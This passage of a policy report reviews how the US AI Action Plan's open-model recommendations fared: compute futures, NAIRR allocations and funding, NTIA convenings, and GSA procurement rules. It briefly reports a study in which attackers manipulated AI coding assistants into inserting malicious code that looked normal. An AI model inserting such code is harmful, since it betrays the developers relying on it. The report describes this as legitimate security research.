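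*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses by 29 October and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. Fifteen months after the plan was published, the United States had several price indices and at least one small tradable product, but the large exchanges were still waiting for the CFTC, which the recommendation does not mention, to act on their futures.

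### Nvidia's financing agreements

On 10 August 2026, the day before CME announced its launch date, Nvidia said it had signed memoranda of understanding with six financial institutions: Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Their joint press release gave a target of more than $500 billion of outside capital "over time" (Apollo, 2026). The money would fund AI data centres for Nvidia's customers, including leading AI labs, other large businesses and cloud companies. The memoranda are statements of intent, and the partnerships still needed final agreements when the Wilson Center completed its audit on 27 August.

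The deals will use compute as collateral for new debt, according to Gillespie (2026) in Fortune. Typically, a cloud company would borrow money to buy chips, pledge the chips to the lender and repay the loan by renting them out. If the company failed, the lender could take the chips and sell or rent them. The lender therefore has to estimate what a used chip will be worth in several years. Nvidia says it may in some cases support that residual value for up to 25% of a project, which presumably means it would bear part of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected.

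This would be a market in loans, not the market in computing time that the plan asked for, so a startup couldn't use it to rent 1,000 chips for three months. But the way lenders judge risk helps explain why long contracts for computing time are so common. The research firm SemiAnalysis writes that most banks still understand little about the compute market and rely on either a guarantee or a promise from a customer with a strong credit rating to rent the capacity. This gives a data-centre owner who wants a cheap loan a reason to sign up one big tenant for years.

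Futures could weaken that link. An owner of 1,000 chips could sell 1,000 CME contracts for each of the next 36 months, which would roughly fix its income without tying the chips to any one tenant. It could then show the lender a predictable income while renting the chips out three months at a time. Don Wilson, a trading entrepreneur, makes a related argument in an article by Kutler (2026) that tools for managing risk would lower the cost of capital. His firm, DRW, backs Silicon Data and stands to gain if such tools catch on. The argument is still plausible, but it depends on finding buyers for the contracts for distant months, and SemiAnalysis, which sells its own price index, found no active derivatives market for GPU rentals.

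### Small buyers and open models

So far these products mainly help the people who finance and own data centres. Nvidia describes the intended borrowers as "qualified" AI labs, enterprises and clouds, which would exclude most university groups and young companies. Those groups and companies might gain later if the financing led to more data centres and more competition for the hyperscalers, but while chips are scarce the largest customers could take most of the new capacity.

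CME's contract is small enough for a startup, since it covers one chip-month, worth about $2,200 at $3 an hour. It protects buyers against price rises, which meant that a researcher with a fixed grant could buy about a quarter fewer on-demand H100 hours in June 2026 than in October 2025. But few labs will want to open a futures account and put up more cash on days when the price falls. Small buyers are more likely to benefit through an intermediary, as some households do when they buy heating oil at a fixed winter price from a dealer who trades the futures. A cloud company could sell three-month rentals at a guaranteed price and carry the risk itself.

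Cheaper compute would produce more open models only where cost holds back a developer who would publish the weights. It would help developers of closed models just as much, and they buy far more of it. It would also not enable a small developer to compete with the best closed models of 2026. The lab in the example could train a useful model, but if it used H100s at 40% of their top speed, its three months would yield roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

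The effect on the use of open models may be larger. Someone who downloads a model has to find chips to run it on, so lower rents make open weights more attractive compared with a closed service. Running a model does not require a huge cluster, so the compute used for it is the kind that most resembles a commodity. The CFTC raises the possibility of futures on a set volume of model output, measured in tokens. Open-weight models would suit such a contract well, since many hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

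Academics are the developers most likely to publish everything, including their training data, but a market may help them the least. Most university labs could not afford $6.6 million for three months, let alone $52.6 million for a three-year contract.

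## Shared computing for researchers and the federal research plan

The Action Plan's second and third recommendations on open models would give academics free computing by building on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Under the fourth, OSTP would publish a new plan for federal AI research. By December 2026, NSF had done much of what the Action Plan recommended for NAIRR, but OSTP had apparently still not published the research plan.

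### How NAIRR began and who contributes

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to work with OSTP on a task force to study whether a shared national resource was feasible and how to sustain one. NSF records that the task force began work in June 2021, finished in April 2023 and recommended building NAIRR in phases. The pilot opened in January 2024. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* attributes the pilot to Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI. Trump revoked that order, but the pilot continued and the Action Plan adopted it.

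NAIRR mainly gives researchers access to computers, models and data that other organisations own. Of the first 35 projects, 27 used supercomputers that NSF already funded. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations contribute. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The Department of Energy offered time on Summit, one of its supercomputers.

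Other pledges are much smaller. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic offered ten researchers on climate-related projects access to its Claude model. Both offers mainly give access to closed models. More useful offers for work on open models include Meta's pledge to support research on Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's contributions, which began with Dolma, a very large open dataset for training language models.

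### Applying for an allocation

Researchers apply to NAIRR for a set amount of time on a machine or access to a service, called an allocation, not for money. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from the grant-writing software company Granted, explains the procedure. An applicant submits a form and a three-page description of the project. Requests that arrive by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of the next month. A start-up allocation lasts about three months and lets a team test its code and measure how much computing it needs. A full research allocation lasts about a year.

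Researchers and teachers at American universities can apply, as can non-profits and government agencies. Graduate students need a letter from their adviser. Startups and small businesses qualify only if they already hold a federal grant, which excludes many of the young companies that the Action Plan's compute market is meant to help.

NAIRR recipients must publish their results and make the products of their work publicly available. This requirement ties NAIRR to open models more closely than the Action Plan's wording does. A team that trains a model on NAIRR would presumably have to release something, though a paper and some code might be enough, without the weights.

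Allocations vary widely in size. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* gives the example of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and received 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a supercomputer in Texas. Nvidia's contribution gives a team at least four DGX nodes for at least a month, according to Granted. A DGX node normally has eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours.

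### More resources from companies

Under the second recommendation, the government would work with leading technology companies to give researchers more private-sector computing, models, data and software through the pilot. The recommendation sets no amount, so any new contribution would count as progress.

The number of partners does not appear to have grown much. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, published in 2026, counts 28 private-sector contributors, and the agency's announcement that September refers to "over 25". NSF's list of each partner's contributions still describes the 2022 farm census data as "forthcoming", so parts of it probably date from the pilot's first months, and it is not much help in judging what companies have added since July 2025. NSF announced Voltage Park, a cloud company, as an additional partner during the pilot.

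Free computing from companies is also less dependable for researchers than computing the government pays for. A company decides which chips to lend and to how many teams, and it can lend less when its paying customers want more. Microsoft, for example, offers "select" projects its A100 chips with fast links between servers. The A100, which is one generation older than the H100, is adequate for many studies, but a team training a competitive model would need more chips or more time than with H100s.

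### The operations centre

The third recommendation, for a "lean and sustainable" operations capability, concerns the staff and software that connect researchers to these resources. On 2 September 2025, six weeks after the Action Plan came out, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run an operations centre, with full proposals due on 4 February 2026. Nathan Lambert had written on the day of the plan's release that, as far as he knew, this work was largely under way. The plan therefore probably gave political support to a step NSF already wanted to take.

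NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) reported for the San Diego centre on 1 September, in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, that the award is worth $35 million over five years. The two centres will run a single national website for NAIRR, coordinate the organisations that lend resources, train users and help them with problems. They will also move suitable parts of the pilot into the long-term programme.

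The centre's budget is small, at $7 million a year, but Granted argues that the main obstacle for researchers was never the number of GPUs. A researcher at a smaller university had no obvious place to apply, nobody to ask when a job failed and no assurance that NAIRR would exist in 18 months. An operations centre can fix the first two problems fairly cheaply.

It is less clear whether NAIRR is now sustainable. A five-year award is an improvement on the pilot, a two-year demonstration that was due to end in January 2026. But the word "permanent" in Granted's headline is too strong, because the award has an end date, NSF depends on Congress for its budget every year, and much of the computing still comes from donors who have made no comparable commitment.

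NAIRR's reach has grown quickly. The Wilson Center's August 2026 audit used figures from earlier that year of more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in all 50 states, Washington and Puerto Rico. NSF gave a figure of over 800 research projects when it announced the operations centre, and Bruch gives about 900 research teams and educators for the first two and a half years. These figures count slightly different things, so the rise from 600 to 900 is not an exact growth rate. They also cover only access to NAIRR and don't measure the results of users' work.

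NSF is also adding regional computing hubs. According to Granted, the programme will make about ten awards totalling roughly $100 million, with proposals due on 4 November 2026. NSF will pay for coordination and training, but the universities and their partners must supply the computers.

### The CREATE AI Act

By mid-2026 Congress had moved closer to writing NAIRR into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the CREATE AI Act with Democratic support in March 2025 to establish NAIRR by statute. The House Science Committee approved an amended version 29–0 on 25 June 2026. At the start of September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that vote as the latest action, so the bill had not yet passed the House. A Senate bill, S. 4441, would set up NAIRR within NSF no later than a year after becoming law, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial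 tracker.

The amended House bill provides for an "Operating Entity" that NSF would select (House Science Committee, 2026). The entity closely resembles the centre NSF has since funded. If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a later administration to let the arrangement lapse, but it would not guarantee money, because Congress often authorises a programme in one law and then gives it little or nothing in the annual spending bills.

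Obernolte has also included NAIRR in a much larger draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would override many state AI laws. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would let NAIRR accept donations of cash, services and property from companies. Clear authority to take cash would be valuable, since the operations centre could then rent whatever researchers lacked. But a House Democratic commission on AI declined to support the draft. NAIRR has a better chance of becoming law in its own bill, which nobody on the committee opposed, than in one that also overrides state laws.

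### One strong model or many studies

Lambert welcomed the NAIRR recommendations but thought they would not produce good open models. NAIRR gives small amounts of computing to many groups, which Lambert called crucial, but training a strong model needs a large amount in one place. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that if the government spreads a big pool across all of academia, there is "too little compute for models to get trained at any one location".

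A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens of text, would need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Granted puts the pilot's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, citing NSF. That equals the top speed of some 3,800 H100s, if the figure refers to the kind of arithmetic normally used in training.

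| Amount of computing | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Four Nvidia nodes for a month, if they contain H100s | 23,000 |
| One team's equal share of a year's pilot capacity, with 360 teams | 93,000 |
| Training the 32-billion-parameter model | 810,000 |
| Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 | 2.3 million |
| The pilot's total capacity for a year | 33 million |

The figure of 360 teams a year is the 900 teams the pilot has reached divided by two and a half years. The R1 row is based on the 37 billion parameters active at a time and DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens. Neither training figure includes the experiments and failed runs before the final model, which can add a lot.

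An equal share of the pilot would cover about a ninth of the final training run for the smaller model. The four Nvidia nodes would take nearly three years to complete that run. A team with either allocation could fine-tune an existing model or train a small one, but it could not produce a general model that many people would choose over the best free alternatives.

However, the totals also suggest that concentrating capacity on one model would leave most of it for other researchers. The 32-billion-parameter model would take about 2.4% of the pilot's yearly capacity, and a model on R1's scale about 7%, so NAIRR could in principle train one of them every year and leave more than nine-tenths for everyone else. This would be difficult in practice because the capacity belongs to many owners, at sites too far apart to train one model together efficiently, and some of the machines also serve other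 users.

Some of NAIRR's resources come in larger allocations. One partner pledged a million GPU-hours, which would be enough to train the smaller model if the chips were H100s and a single team got all the hours. Another set aside 100,000 hours to help researchers train a scientific model. The most promising resource is a "Deep Partnership" track that, according to Granted, gives selected teams access to thousands of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips through NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility. A thousand of these chips for a month would probably be enough to train the 32-billion-parameter model.

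None of this would let universities match the leading companies. The pilot's computers, all working together, would need about two years to complete a single training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

The case for spreading compute widely is that most good research does not require training a large model. Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's computing infrastructure office, argued in the presentation *Broadening Access to AI Resources* (Antypas, 2024) that many potential contributors lacked access to resources that were costly and hard to navigate. Small allocations of compute let them try ideas that a committee choosing one big project would probably never hear about.

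NSF's examples support this argument fairly well. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output still looked normal. Researchers at Cornell built a simulated environment in which AI systems untie, tie and transform knots, and found that the systems performed worse as the knots became more complex. Doctoral students at the University of Utah are testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. NSF might have had none of these studies if it had devoted all its computing to one model. Supporting 900 small projects is also less risky than supporting a single large one, because a few failures among them matter little.

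But much of this work depends on others publishing good models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a Northeastern University project that uses NAIRR resources, lets researchers examine what happens inside large language models as they process text. It needs the weights of good, current models, which Lambert had warned could become scarce.

NAIRR should therefore spread its resources widely by default, provided that someone else funds a few strong, fully open models for its users to study. NSF has accepted part of this argument, since, according to an NSF bulletin, it is putting $75 million into such models at the Allen Institute for AI, and Nvidia is adding $77 million. NSF's share is more than twice the operations centre's five-year award.

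### The missing research plan

The fourth recommendation asks OSTP to publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal spending on AI research. OSTP had already started. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, cites a call for public comments on such a plan dated 29 April 2025, almost three months before the Action Plan. In NSF's summary, the call emphasised fundamental research that serves broad public interests and not only near-term markets, and named infrastructure for AI researchers as a priority.

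A strategy of this kind provides no funding, but it can influence how agencies spend their existing budgets. An NSF official drafting a call for proposals can cite it, and an agency can use it to justify funding one programme over another when budgets are tight. For open models, it could direct agencies to fund public training datasets, or to expect researchers to publish the weights of models they train with federal money. It could also set the share of NSF's computing that goes to a few large projects.

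The Action Plan does not call for any of these. According to the American Institute of Physics, the plan's priorities for the strategy are "theoretical, computational, and experimental research" to advance AI, along with interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers, who study how models produce their outputs, usually need access to weights, so open models might benefit indirectly.

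The plan was still missing in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* on 20 August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, almost certainly this one. In early December, the White House page for OSTP news showed no such plan among its releases from late May to 29 October, the date of its newest item. OSTP may have published the plan somewhere less obvious, but that would be odd for a document meant to guide every agency that funds AI research.

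The delay is surprising, since this should have been the easiest of the five recommendations to finish. NSF took just over 13 months to set up the NAIRR operations centre, even though it had to run a competition and find $35 million.

One possible explanation is that other documents now serve much of the strategy's purpose. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent agencies a memo in September 2025 that put AI and quantum computing at the top of the research priorities for fiscal year 2027. The memo probably has more influence than a separate AI strategy would, because Vought's office prepares the president's budget. NSF cites the memo in its budget request as the basis for reorganising its investments.

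OSTP also released a broader report on renewing American science in July 2026. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) argued that two recent White House documents could change which scientists and projects the government funds. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) followed a month later. It covers military and other security-related research and refers to a further priorities memo for 2028.

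These documents offer officials little guidance on open-model research beyond the few sentences in the Action Plan. The security strategy names AI as one of 15 critical technology areas and lists 12 subfields, but Stan found no reference to open weights or open-source software in its 24 pages. The strategy states that its lists are not comprehensive, so the omission is not a rejection of open models.

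### Research budgets for 2026 and 2027

The administration has asked for more AI research while proposing to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of it. For fiscal year 2026 it requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 57% less than Congress had provided the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress largely rejected the cut and appropriated $8.75 billion, as ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports. The administration then proposed nearly the same cut again, requesting $3.96 billion in discretionary money for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

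These requests largely protect AI. NSF asked for $655 million for AI in both years, slightly more than the $636 million it planned to spend in 2024. This would be about a sixth of its discretionary budget for 2027. AAU, an association of research universities, still counts AI among the areas facing substantial cuts. Its *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) estimates current AI spending at about $700 million a year, which would make the overall reduction for AI about 6%.

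The 2026 request would also have moved AI money between fields. Computer science would have received $285 million, down from $342 million in 2024, while AI funding for biology would have risen from $20 million to $50 million and for the main earth-science programmes from $2 million to $24 million. These changes would have favoured scientists who use AI over those who study or build it. NAIRR can serve both groups, but it is housed in the computer science directorate, whose AI funding would have fallen by about 17%. The request promised continued support for the pilot but gave no separate amount for it.

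The largest new commitment is to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The administration announced more than $5 billion for it on 22 July 2026. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee the same day that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. NAIRR's new operators say their centre fits the mission, which may help them defend their budget.

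Universities also need people to use the computing, and the government is becoming less generous in supporting them. A lab can still obtain GPUs with a three-page request, but it may not have a student to write the training code. Granted reports that NSF expects to award 1,500 graduate research fellowships in its 2027 competition, down from nearly 2,600.

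## Adoption by smaller businesses and by the federal government

The fifth recommendation is for NTIA to "convene stakeholders to help drive adoption" of open models by small and medium-sized businesses. NTIA appears to have held no meeting on open models. The plan makes no similar recommendation for federal agencies, although it gives government use as one of its reasons for supporting open models. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted this gap as soon as the plan came out. Agencies' use of open models therefore depends mainly on general purchasing rules, which have changed a good deal since July 2025.

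### What stops a small firm

Open models are free to download, but businesses have to pay for the computing power to run them. The smallest useful models run on a good laptop. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 30 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, plus some working memory, so it fits on a single H100 chip. Renting that chip around the clock costs about $1,970 a month at $2.70 an hour, the median price Nvidia gave for June 2026. If a closed service charged $30 a month per employee (an illustrative price), a firm would need about 66 users before renting the chip became cheaper.

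Somebody also has to install the model, connect it to the firm's files and fix it when it breaks. If this work takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, it adds about $3,100 a month, which is more than the chip costs. That raises the break-even point to about 170 users, far more than most small businesses employ.

A firm can avoid most of these costs by paying a hosting company per token to run the model. It can still choose among models and switch hosts if the price rises, but its data goes to an outside company. This is probably the sensible option for most small firms. The plan's argument about sensitive data applies to the minority with a strong reason to keep their data in-house, such as medical practices or defence subcontractors.

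A firm that runs its own model is also responsible for securing it. The firm has to control who can reach the server, install updates and check that the weights really came from the developer, since anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. Weight files in some older formats can run hidden code when loaded. The MIT License, which DeepSeek used for R1, is short and permissive but disclaims any warranty, while other developers write their own licences with conditions on use. A firm without a lawyer may not know whether those conditions allow it to build a product on the model, and it may have no supplier to call if the model gives a customer bad advice.

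The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, is more optimistic about costs. It argued in December 2026 that open weights lower AI costs and bring other benefits to firms across industry sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This claim is plausible for firms that use a hosting provider or run a model heavily, but much less plausible for a ten-person business with its own server.

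### NTIA's meetings

A convening can help with problems that many firms share, for example by producing a plain guide to licences, a standard secure set-up or a list of companies that offer support, but it cannot pay for chips or engineers. NTIA did similar work in 2018, when it brought companies together to work out how suppliers should list the components inside their software. In 2021, under a presidential order on cybersecurity, it published the minimum contents of such a list. The meetings produced something useful, but suppliers to the government had no strong reason to adopt it until the order.

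NTIA would not have had trouble finding people to invite, since its consultation on open weights under Biden drew more than 300 comments (NTIA, 2024).

It has also carried out part of a very similar recommendation in the plan, to bring industry and government together to discuss supply chains for robots and drones. Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, told a House subcommittee on 30 June 2026 that about 100 people had attended a robotics meeting on 10 March and that a drone meeting would follow (*Written Statement of Arielle Roth*, 2026). Roth did not mention open models. The published result of the robotics meeting is a blog post by NTIA (2026) that lists participants' concerns, including a lack of engineers and reliance on foreign parts. A meeting on open models might well have produced a similar list, which would help small firms only if someone acted on it.

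Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no NTIA meeting, notice or report on open models under the plan. The searches included the term "super intelligence", which federal agencies have had to use instead of "artificial intelligence" since a presidential order of 29 September, according to the Commerce Department's website. NTIA may have spoken to companies privately, but that would do little for the thousands of small firms the recommendation is meant to reach.

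The most likely reason is that NTIA had more urgent work. Roth's testimony was mostly about radio spectrum and broadband, where Congress has set deadlines and provided billions of dollars. The recommendation on open models has no deadline or funding. NTIA does have some contact with small businesses about AI, since one of its sites lists a webinar for them, *Introduction to AI*. But the webinar's description names ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, both closed products, as its examples of generative AI.

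The government may also lose some of its best channels for reaching small firms. Hujber, writing for SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, reports that the administration's 2027 budget would end federal funding for Small Business Development Centers and for SCORE, a network of volunteer business mentors. Congress would have to agree to the cuts. Advisers from both programs already meet owners who are deciding what software to buy, and NTIA has no comparable network.

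Even a successful campaign might have done more for Chinese developers than for American ones, given what startups were already using.

### A toolbox for federal buyers

The plan's most relevant recommendation for federal agencies, in its section on government adoption, is that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, create an "AI procurement toolbox" with the White House budget office. Any agency should be able to choose easily among several models and see how other agencies use AI, and should have "ample flexibility to customize models to their own ends", according to the plan's text at AGORA.

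Open models probably have an advantage in customisation. An agency that processes disability claims could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own forms and past decisions, keep the tuned model and run it wherever it likes. Some closed services also offer fine-tuning, but the customer can use the tuned model only through the developer's service, and only while the developer supports it.

The federal purchasing system puts open models at a disadvantage because it deals with sellers. A company with a closed model has staff to apply for a listing, answer questionnaires and negotiate a discount, but free weights bring in no sales revenue to pay for this work. Small companies that host or adapt open models could do it, but the Wilson Center found that even well-financed startups struggle with federal contracting because a first contract can take twice as long as the time between their funding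 rounds.

In a 2023 interview with FedScoop, Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had proposed going much further and requiring open source in government purchasing. He argued that this would save the government from having to "pay twice for stuff". Whitney McNamara of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies thought the plan was the wrong place to be so prescriptive, because proprietary software is often appropriate. McNamara is right about a blanket requirement, which would have excluded the best models of the time. A milder rule that the toolbox always include some open models would have avoided that problem, but the plan has no such rule.

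### USAi, OneGov and Llama

GSA has since built most of the toolbox. Its main parts are a buying guide called Buy AI, a shared platform called USAi and a set of government-wide discount agreements called OneGov. According to GovCIO, USAi opened in August 2025 with a chat assistant, code generation, document summaries and tools for comparing models. At launch, it offered Meta's Llama alongside closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

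Under the first OneGov agreements on AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 for a year's access to their closed models, so agencies had little financial reason to consider an open model. The closed services also came with hosting and support.

GSA added Llama to OneGov in September 2025. The weights were already free, so there was no discount to negotiate. GSA instead agreed to check Llama against federal requirements so that each agency would not have to. For an open model, this may be more useful than a discount, because a developer that is not selling the model has little reason to do the paperwork.

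The price advantage of closed models has since shrunk. In September 2026, a discount on usage replaced OpenAI's flat fee (Robles, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, 2026). The new agreement runs through 2028 (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). Also in September 2026, GSA began charging agencies for USAi (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026). A GSA official told FedScoop that in return, GSA aimed to pass on its OneGov savings and handle acquisition and testing (*What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). An agency that pays for each token can save money by sending routine work to a cheaper open model, which it could not do under a flat fee.

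It is hard to tell how many agencies do this. The Pentagon reported in June 2026 that its platform, GenAI.mil, had passed 1.5 million users, but GovCIO gives no breakdown between open and closed models. Besides USAi, one example is a version of Llama running on the International Space Station, which Meta and the contractor Booz Allen announced in 2025. A local model is useful there because the link to Earth is limited. But examples chosen by a developer are poor evidence of general use. According to the Wilson Center, the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so better figures may not exist.

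### The neutrality rule

The plan also recommends that the government contract only with developers of frontier language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" made this binding on agencies by requiring them to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the budget office issued guidance telling agencies to obtain documents from vendors, such as a summary of how the model works and its limits, as well as a way for users to report bad outputs.

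An open model is easier to check for bias than a closed one because outsiders can ask one fixed version thousands of questions, publish the results and let others repeat the test. The operator of a closed service can change the model between tests. If an agency finds bias in an open model, it can try to remove it with further training.

However, the rule gives developers a reason to comply only if they have a federal contract to lose. A university group that posted its model's weights two years ago has no reason to fill in a federal questionnaire. Even if it did, its assurances would cover only the original model, and a few days of fine-tuning could make a neutral model partisan.

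GSA's June 2026 draft contract clause implementing the rule included the unbiased AI principles and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, drops the ban and most mentions of the principles (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it showed how unworkable the requirement was (Will, *Hallelujah*, 2026).

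The government still has considerable power under the clause. It can suspend a model at any time and test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found too vague. The government can also ask for documents and testing methods related to the principles, though a contractor offering an open-weight model with secret training data may have little to hand over.

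### Who answers for a modified copy

The June draft would have required contractors to pass many of their obligations down to the companies whose models they used. Nvidia objected that publishers of open models could not comply, since they may have no dealings with the government and never see its data, so the rule would exclude their models from federal contracts. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for a model it did not control, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

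GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. Under the final clause, most obligations pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the publisher of a downloaded model normally does not handle any. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. The table shows how these rules seem to apply to three ways of obtaining a model.

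| How the agency gets the model | Who can change the weights | Who answers to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's platform gives access to another company's closed model | The model's developer | The contractor |
| A contractor adapts an open model and runs it for the agency | The contractor | The contractor |
| The agency downloads an open model and adapts it | The agency | No outside company |

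Palantir's objection is strongest for closed models, where the contractor is responsible for behaviour that it can influence only from outside. A contractor can retrain an open model, freeze a version that has passed its tests or replace it. Freezing is particularly useful because the clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that makes a model notably more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance, and a contractor's own copy changes only if the contractor changes it.

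The clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, but a contractor that downloads finished weights did not choose the original training data and may be unable to find out what was in it.

In the third case, the clause probably does not apply, because it covers only AI that the government buys. If the agency's modified copy then misleads the public, the agency has nobody to sue or suspend. It also has nobody else to blame, and that alone may deter a cautious official.

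Unlike the Action Plan, GSA's clause distinguishes fully open models from open-weight ones. Contractors do not have to pass requirements on foreign control down to fully open models, but Will reports that this exception does not cover open-weight models. This gives contractors a small practical reason to prefer fully open models, such as those from the Allen Institute for AI.

### Running a model on an agency's own systems

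An agency that wants its own copy downloads the weights from the developer and checks that they are genuine. It then loads them onto a server with enough GPUs, installs software to handle requests, and sets up logins and usage logs. It can fine-tune the model or connect it to internal documents. On a classified or disconnected network, staff can carry the files in and run the model without any link to the developer.

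Before people can use a system for government work, a senior official has to sign an authorisation to operate. Federal law requires agencies to manage information security risks, and NIST provides the method. Staff rate how much harm a breach would do, then choose and install suitable security controls, which an assessor tests. The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the agency keeps monitoring the system. The authorisation covers the whole system, so an agency may not run a downloaded model merely because another agency already uses it.

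Cloud services go through a related programme, FedRAMP, which lets agencies reuse one security review. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies this way in August 2026, through an authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise, as Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). An agency can also run an open model on an authorised cloud and rely on the cloud's existing review for the buildings, networks and machines. It must still secure and assess the parts it adds, including the model server, work that the seller of a closed service would handle.

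The savings depend on volume. A server with eight H100s can hold many open-weight models, though not R1 at one byte per parameter. At $2.70 per chip-hour, it costs about $15,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. If a closed service charged $5 per million tokens, again an illustrative price, the agency would have to process about 3.2 billion tokens a month to break even, or more than 5,000 tokens a second if it used the server only during office hours. A large department might reach that volume, but a small agency would be better off sharing a server or paying a host by the token.

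For many agencies, the stronger arguments for open-weight models are data confidentiality and independence from suppliers. But an agency with its own copy has to find and fix security flaws, test each new version, and notice when a better model has made its own obsolete. It also has to check that fine-tuning, on claims forms for example, has not made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

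## The aim of leading American open models

In the text hosted by AGORA, the open-models section sets one goal for the models themselves, to "ensure America has leading open models founded on American values". None of the section's five recommended actions involves funding such a model or asking anyone to build one. Chinese open models were just overtaking American ones in total downloads when the plan came out, and by late 2026 they were far ahead.

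### What a supplier gains from a free download

The plan's reasoning is that open models could become global standards, and that the country whose models others build on gains influence. A developer who downloads Alibaba's Qwen writes software around it, fine-tunes it and often publishes the result. The next developer then finds more tools and advice for Qwen than for its rivals. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

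The supplier earns nothing from the download. But it gains the attention of researchers, whose published improvements it can use for free, and some users may later pay it for hosting or a larger model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found several such strategies among Chinese developers but called it uncertain whether any would work as a business in the long run.

Users of open models depend less on the supplier than customers of a closed service do, because they can keep the versions they have downloaded. But they may also want later versions, and the terms can change. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A firm affected by such changes would have to pay, keep an ageing model, or retune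 and retest its software on another one.

Researchers may lose more if they are cut off from Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that this would be a big problem for research (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

The plan's argument is probably strongest when applied to foreign governments. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that countries worried about their sovereignty may prefer a Chinese model they can control to a contract with an American provider. A good American open model would give them a third choice, unlike more exports of closed American services.

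### Whether values survive modification

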